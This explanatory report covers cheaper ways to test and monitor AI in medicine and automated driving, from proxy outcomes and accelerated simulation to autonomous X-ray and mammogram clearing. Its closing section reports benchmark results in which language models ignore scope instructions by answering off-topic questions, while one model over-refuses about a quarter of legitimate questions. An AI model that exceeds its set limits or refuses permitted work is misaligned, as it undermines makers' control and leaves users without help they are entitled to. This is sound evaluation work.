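Testers can also label a larger share of a rare group. In three months the hospital produces 30,000 summaries, 600 of them for the group that makes up 2% of patients. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 from this group. At an error rate of 10%, the margin for the group would be roughly 13 points. If doctors check 300 summaries from the group and 700 others, the group's margin shrinks to 3.4 points or less, while the margin for the whole hospital grows only from 1.9 to 2.2 points. To calculate the overall average, testers then give each checked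 summary from the group a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 42.

This works because the 600 summaries already exist. Measuring the alert's sensitivity in the same group would still take the hospital 25 months, even with a machine grader or a better choice of cases, because so few of those patients deteriorate.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring should be based on tests that need few labels. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Brawand and colleagues date this review to 2021, so the share may have changed. These methods can't reduce the labelling work for a product without a monitoring plan, because it has no regular labelled test.

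### Outcomes that stand in for others

When the true outcome comes late or takes a specialist to establish, testers often use a *proxy*, another outcome that is quicker or cheaper to record. In the Stanford audit, doctors said whether a patient's death would surprise them, and the testers used those answers instead of waiting to see who died.

The best-known medical failure of a proxy involved health spending. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients and found that it predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same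 risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Spending was a tempting choice because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, cost is available in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

A larger test would not have revealed the problem if it used the same proxy. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but hospitals spend $10,000 a year on each patient in one group and $7,000 in the other. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the second group as less in need, and comparing its predictions with spending records will show that it is accurate, however many records the test includes.

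Testers can treat a proxy like a machine grader, measuring the true outcome in a random sample and using the difference to correct the proxy's average. They have to do this separately for each group, because a proxy can be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another. The correction can also go out of date, for example if a change in insurance alters how much hospitals spend on patients with the same illness. If the true outcome is five years away, testers cannot check the proxy on current patients and have to assume that the relation they found in earlier patients still holds.

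### Making danger common in a simulator

In driving, the costly part of a test is often the distance a car has to cover before anything dangerous happens. Accelerated simulation makes dangerous situations frequent and then corrects for having done so. The correction is again a weight:

**weight = chance of the situation on the road / chance of the situation in the simulator**

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles on real roads, and the car under test crashes in 1 of every 100 such cases. The car then has one crash of this kind per million miles. A simulator includes a cut-in every two miles, which is 5,000 times as often as on the road, so each crash is given a weight of 1/5,000. Over 20,000 simulated miles there are 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. With that weight, the 100 crashes count as 0.02 crashes in 20,000 miles, or one per million miles. Observing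 100 such crashes on the road would take about 100 million miles.

In 2023 Shuo Feng (not the Feng who studied updates to medical software) and colleagues described an influential version of this in *Nature*. They trained the simulated drivers around the car to create dangerous situations, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, which makes such training difficult, so they removed those moments from the training data and called the method dense reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later used this method to adapt the tests to the car, and compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rates of three automated vehicles.

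A maker can run each new software version through the same simulated miles with little human work, which makes this method attractive for a system that changes often. But it saves work only if the simulator is realistic enough. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the maker assumed, the true crash rate from them is twice the estimate. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, the estimate is also too low. A simulator without floods would not have shown how Waymo's cars behave on flooded streets.

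These errors matter less when engineers only want to find faults. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) credits dense reinforcement learning with actively exposing failures. An engineer can examine such a failure and fix its cause without knowing how often it would happen on the road, but a claim about the crash rate also requires that frequency.

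### Checking the simulator against the road

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines simulated and real driving and allows for an unrealistic simulator. It pairs real and simulated results from the same scenarios, then uses these pairs to correct the average of a much larger number of simulated runs. The formula is the weighted estimator for AI graders, with the simulator's result in place of the grader's verdict. A model trained on some of the pairs can first convert simulated results into predictions of the real ones. This strengthens the correlation, but those pairs can't also be used for the correction.

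In the best reported case, the variance fell by 82.9%, so 138 real samples gave the same precision as 807. A reduction that large requires a correlation of at least 0.91 between the predictions and the real results. Testers can also replace the simulated results with records from an earlier version of the software. This would let them make some use of old evidence without having to state how likely it is that the new version is no worse, but they would still need matching results from both versions to measure the correlation.

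These tests measured quantities that every run provides, such as distances and a car's position in its lane. Luo and colleagues treat rare, extreme events as a separate part of validation. A crash rate is much harder to correct in this way, because a few hundred paired runs will probably contain no real crash.

Evidence that simulations match real crash rates is harder to find than evidence that they match ordinary driving measurements, partly because it takes so many miles to collect. To measure the real crash rate to within about 20%, a company needs around 100 crashes. At the 1.28 crashes per million miles that the IIHS study found for Waymo, this would take 78 million miles, almost five times the estimated distance that Waymo's cars drove on the recalled software before the company replaced it.

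## Tests of reduced inputs and narrower conditions of use

Measurements that take less work make each test smaller, but the hospital still has as many inputs, groups and conditions to test. A maker can reduce that number by using fewer input variables or limiting where and for whom people use the system. The maker can also have the system decide only the cases where its confidence score is highest, and leave the rest to a person.

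### Fewer input variables

Every variable that a model uses can go missing, change its units or get a new code when a laboratory replaces its software. Suppose that each variable changes in one of these ways once every 20 years on average. A model with 60 variables would have three changes a year, compared with about one every three years for a model with six. The smaller model also needs fewer automated checks, which means fewer false alarms. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, testing six inputs daily would give about 22 false alarms a year, compared with 730 for 200 inputs.

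Dropping variables often reduces accuracy only slightly on patients like those in the training data. *Interpretable machine learning for multiclass trajectory prediction in cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome stage* reports that models with 6 variables instead of 60 kept over 98% of their ability to tell patients apart. In *Baseline Neurological Severity and Early Imaging Findings Predict 3-Month Functional Outcome*, a stroke model with three variables had almost the same AUC as one with ten (0.903 and 0.905), and its predicted risks matched the outcomes slightly better. *Development and Validation of Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer* found no significant difference between the models with five and ten predictors, and recommends the smaller one because the other five predictors take time and money to collect.

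A model with fewer inputs can even be more accurate. For deaths after aortic surgery, *Construction and validation of explainable machine learning models to predict in-hospital mortality* reports an AUC of 0.752 for a model with a few variables and 0.666 for one with all of them. Only a small share of the patients died, so the full model probably fitted patterns that arose by chance.

Results from a second hospital are more useful, since it may record the same facts differently. *Data‐driven prediction of prolonged air leak after video‐assisted thoracoscopic surgery* removed variables step by step from models that predict a complication of lung surgery. Accuracy fell gradually at the home hospital. At the second hospital, the models did better with several variables than with only a few, and seven variables worked very well at both. But the second hospital contributed only 154 patients. The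 six-variable models of heart and kidney disease were moderately accurate for 291 outside patients, but we can't tell from this whether 60 variables would have done better.

The case for lower upkeep rests more on reasoning than on measured staff hours, and some of the reasoning counts against it. Losing one variable does more damage when a model has only six. A discarded variable may also have mattered only for a small group, in which case average performance hardly changes even though the model gets worse for that group. Switching to a simpler model is also an update that needs testing.

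Makers can sometimes maintain fewer inputs without dropping information. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* cites earlier work that grouped variables by the medical concept they represent, to cope with a change of record system. Three codes for the same blood test would then count as one input, though someone would still have to keep the list of codes up to date.

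### Narrower operating conditions

Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. If a maker fixes four of the factors, for example by allowing only one type of scanner and only adult patients, 3⁶ or 729 combinations remain. Testing each on 299 cases without a failure would then take about 218,000 cases instead of 17.7 million.

The limits also exclude people. If each of the four independently excludes 10% of cases, the system can serve only 66% of them (0.9⁴). If each excludes 20%, it can serve 41%.

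The excluded people are likely to be those testers have the least evidence about, such as children, patients with several illnesses, patients at small hospitals with older scanners, and residents of places with heavy snow. In the invented hospital, withdrawing the alert from the 2% group would end the 25-month wait for a precise result. But about ten of these patients deteriorate each month, and if the alert works as well for them as for everyone else, they would lose eight correct warnings a month.

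The best evidence on narrower conditions comes from programs that clear chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found better results in the general population than among hospital patients. Pooled sensitivity was 99.9% in the first group and 96.2% in the second, and specificity was 100% and 70%. The individual studies in the review vary much more than these averages suggest:

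| Patients | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Mistakes per 1,000 cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 | 7 | 2.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 50 | 2.4% |
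| United Kingdom, hospital | 3,887 | 15.0% | 13 | 22 | 0.4% |

The program in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. Restricting a program to healthier people can therefore make it look safe even if it is poor at finding disease. The program in Russia had a similar rate of mistakes among the X-rays it cleared but missed only 0.1% of the abnormal ones. However, Vasilev led both that study and the review.

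### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A maker can also narrow when a system is used, case by case, based on the system's own confidence. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to show the effect with a *risk–coverage curve*. Testers rank the outputs by confidence, keep the most confident share and set the rest aside for a person. The share they keep is the coverage, and the error rate within it is the risk. They repeat this for every share, from a single output to all of them.

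*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives such a curve for a language model on 1,218 test cases:

| Share the machine handles | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |

Suppose the hospital's summary program has the same curve. It produces 10,000 summaries a month, of which 731 contain an error, and a doctor takes ten minutes to check one. If doctors have 333 hours, they can check 2,000. If they check the 2,000 in which the program is least confident and correct every error they find, 205 errors remain. If they check a random 2,000 instead, about 585 remain. To reach 205 with random checks, they would have to check about 7,200 summaries, which takes 1,200 hours.

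By the failure-free formula, finding no errors in the 427 cases in the top 35% supports only the claim that the error rate for such cases is below 0.7%. Even that claim is too strong if someone chose the cutoff after seeing where the errors begin.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

In breast screening, two radiologists often read every mammogram, and nearly all the women are healthy. Researchers have therefore asked whether a program could clear the least suspicious mammograms alone. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* calculated the trade-off from 2,652 examinations. A cautious threshold would have given radiologists 17% less to read and left 1% of the cancers unread. With a higher threshold, the figures were 47% and 7%.

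A trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared an AI strategy with standard reading on the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the program cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that reading fell by 63.6% and that detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls for further examination also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. ScreenPoint makes the program, and its counts don't match the detection rates, which imply a difference of about 31 cancers rather than 43. The company also states that US and European regulators have not authorized the program for use without a radiologist.

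The time saved is less than the drop in reading suggests. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for each reading and an hour for each recalled woman. At these rates, the Córdoba strategy would save about 660 hours of reading and add about 220 hours of recalls. Low-risk mammograms are also the quickest to read. In the German data in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examinations that the program tagged as normal took 39 seconds to read on average, and the others took 67. The examinations tagged as normal made up 56.7% of the total but only about 43% of the reading time. If each reading avoided in Córdoba took 39 seconds, the added recalls would use up half of the time saved.

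Hovda and colleagues calculate that breast radiologists in Norway spend 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 of 70.7 full-time positions. If the recall rate then rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would require about 4.6 positions, so radiologists would have more work than before.

The German researchers also simulated leaving all the normal-tagged examinations unread. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group whose radiologists had no AI, and recalls were 15% lower. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, concludes that researchers have not produced the evidence needed to replace the radiologist. A randomized Swedish trial with 105,915 women tested a less drastic design, in which the program only marked suspicious areas and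 determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 44% less reading for radiologists, 29% more detected cancers and no increase in false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, was no worse than with standard double reading.

### Chest X-rays in ordinary hospitals

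Hospital patients' X-rays are harder to clear as normal. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a program for a year at five British hospital sites without letting it affect care. It called 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays (20%) normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper reports this as 0.05% of all X-rays, but it is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, of those the program would have cleared. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink, the program with a European certificate for this use, cleared 9,821 of 37,048 normal X-rays. It also called normal another 426 in which clinicians had reported abnormalities, 15 of them clinically significant.

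The lack of an agreed definition of "normal" is part of the problem. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a normal X-ray for a young patient may look different from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. An AI using a strict definition would clear few older patients, but with a loose one it could miss disease among their long-standing changes. UK law currently requires a human to sign each report, so British hospitals cannot yet let AI report X-rays on its own.

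### The people and cases left over

Critics of these designs worry that excluded patients get worse service. Defenders can reply that a patient whose scan goes to a radiologist gets the same service as before, perhaps sooner because the queue is shorter. This holds only if the hospital keeps enough radiologists. Exclusion can also become permanent, because a system that is never used on a group produces no evidence about how it performs on that group. A silent trial like Storey and colleagues' would avoid this, but someone would have to label the results. Patients the system clears may also be at risk, since Nash and colleagues cite studies that found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

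Radiologists would also be left with the most complex scans, which Nash and colleagues expect to increase fatigue and errors. Without normal scans, radiologists might become less sure of what normal looks like. One advantage is that people find errors more reliably when errors are common, and in the language model's curve, about 26% of the least confident fifth of answers were wrong, compared with 7% overall. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks and mixing some normal scans back in, which would reduce the time saved.

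They also propose that radiologists audit a random sample of the cleared X-rays. This would catch common mistakes but not rare ones. A 5% sample from Storey and colleagues' trial would contain 621 X-rays and, on average, 1.6 significant misses in a year. If an update doubled the miss rate, the audit would find about three, but it would also find three or more about 20% of the time if the miss rate had not changed.

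Confidence scores can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Some methods choose the threshold so that average error stays below a set limit, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that this guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that new cases must behave as if they had been shuffled together with the cases used to set the threshold. A new scanner can break that assumption. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography program went from stored images to 12 working NHS sites, the inputs had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration. A detector of unfamiliar cases can catch some of these shifts, but staff would still need new labels to check the threshold.

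### Whether generative systems can be narrowed

A generative system's use is easy to narrow if its maker controls the inputs. A program that drafts reports on chest X-rays accepts one kind of image, so testers can compare it directly with radiologists. In a large study cited in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers found 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports acceptable. They judged that findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'.

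A chatbot accepts any text, so the FDA doubts that anyone can test every input. The maker usually limits the chatbot with written instructions, but the model may not follow them. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight models instructions for 21 narrow jobs, then asked them questions within each job and exam questions outside it. The table shows the English results for four of the models.

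| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |

Of 500 off-topic questions a month, the Qwen model would answer about three and the Llama model about 150. The Mistral model stayed within its limits partly by refusing a quarter of the people it was meant to serve. Most models refused far fewer off-topic questions when the wording made them look relevant. Reminding a model of its instructions considerably improved its refusals, and newer models may do better.

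An exam question is also easier to recognize as off-topic than a question just outside the chatbot's job. A chatbot that books appointments might be asked whether a patient should stop taking a tablet before a visit, and these results don't show how often it would answer when it should decline. Makers also can't assume that a more capable model will stay within its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in computer security, found that models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they kept to a stated scope.

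A maker that needs a firmer limit can replace the text box with a form or a menu, but this removes the flexibility that people use a chatbot for. If the maker relies on instructions to the model instead, staff have to test refusals as well as answers each time the model changes.
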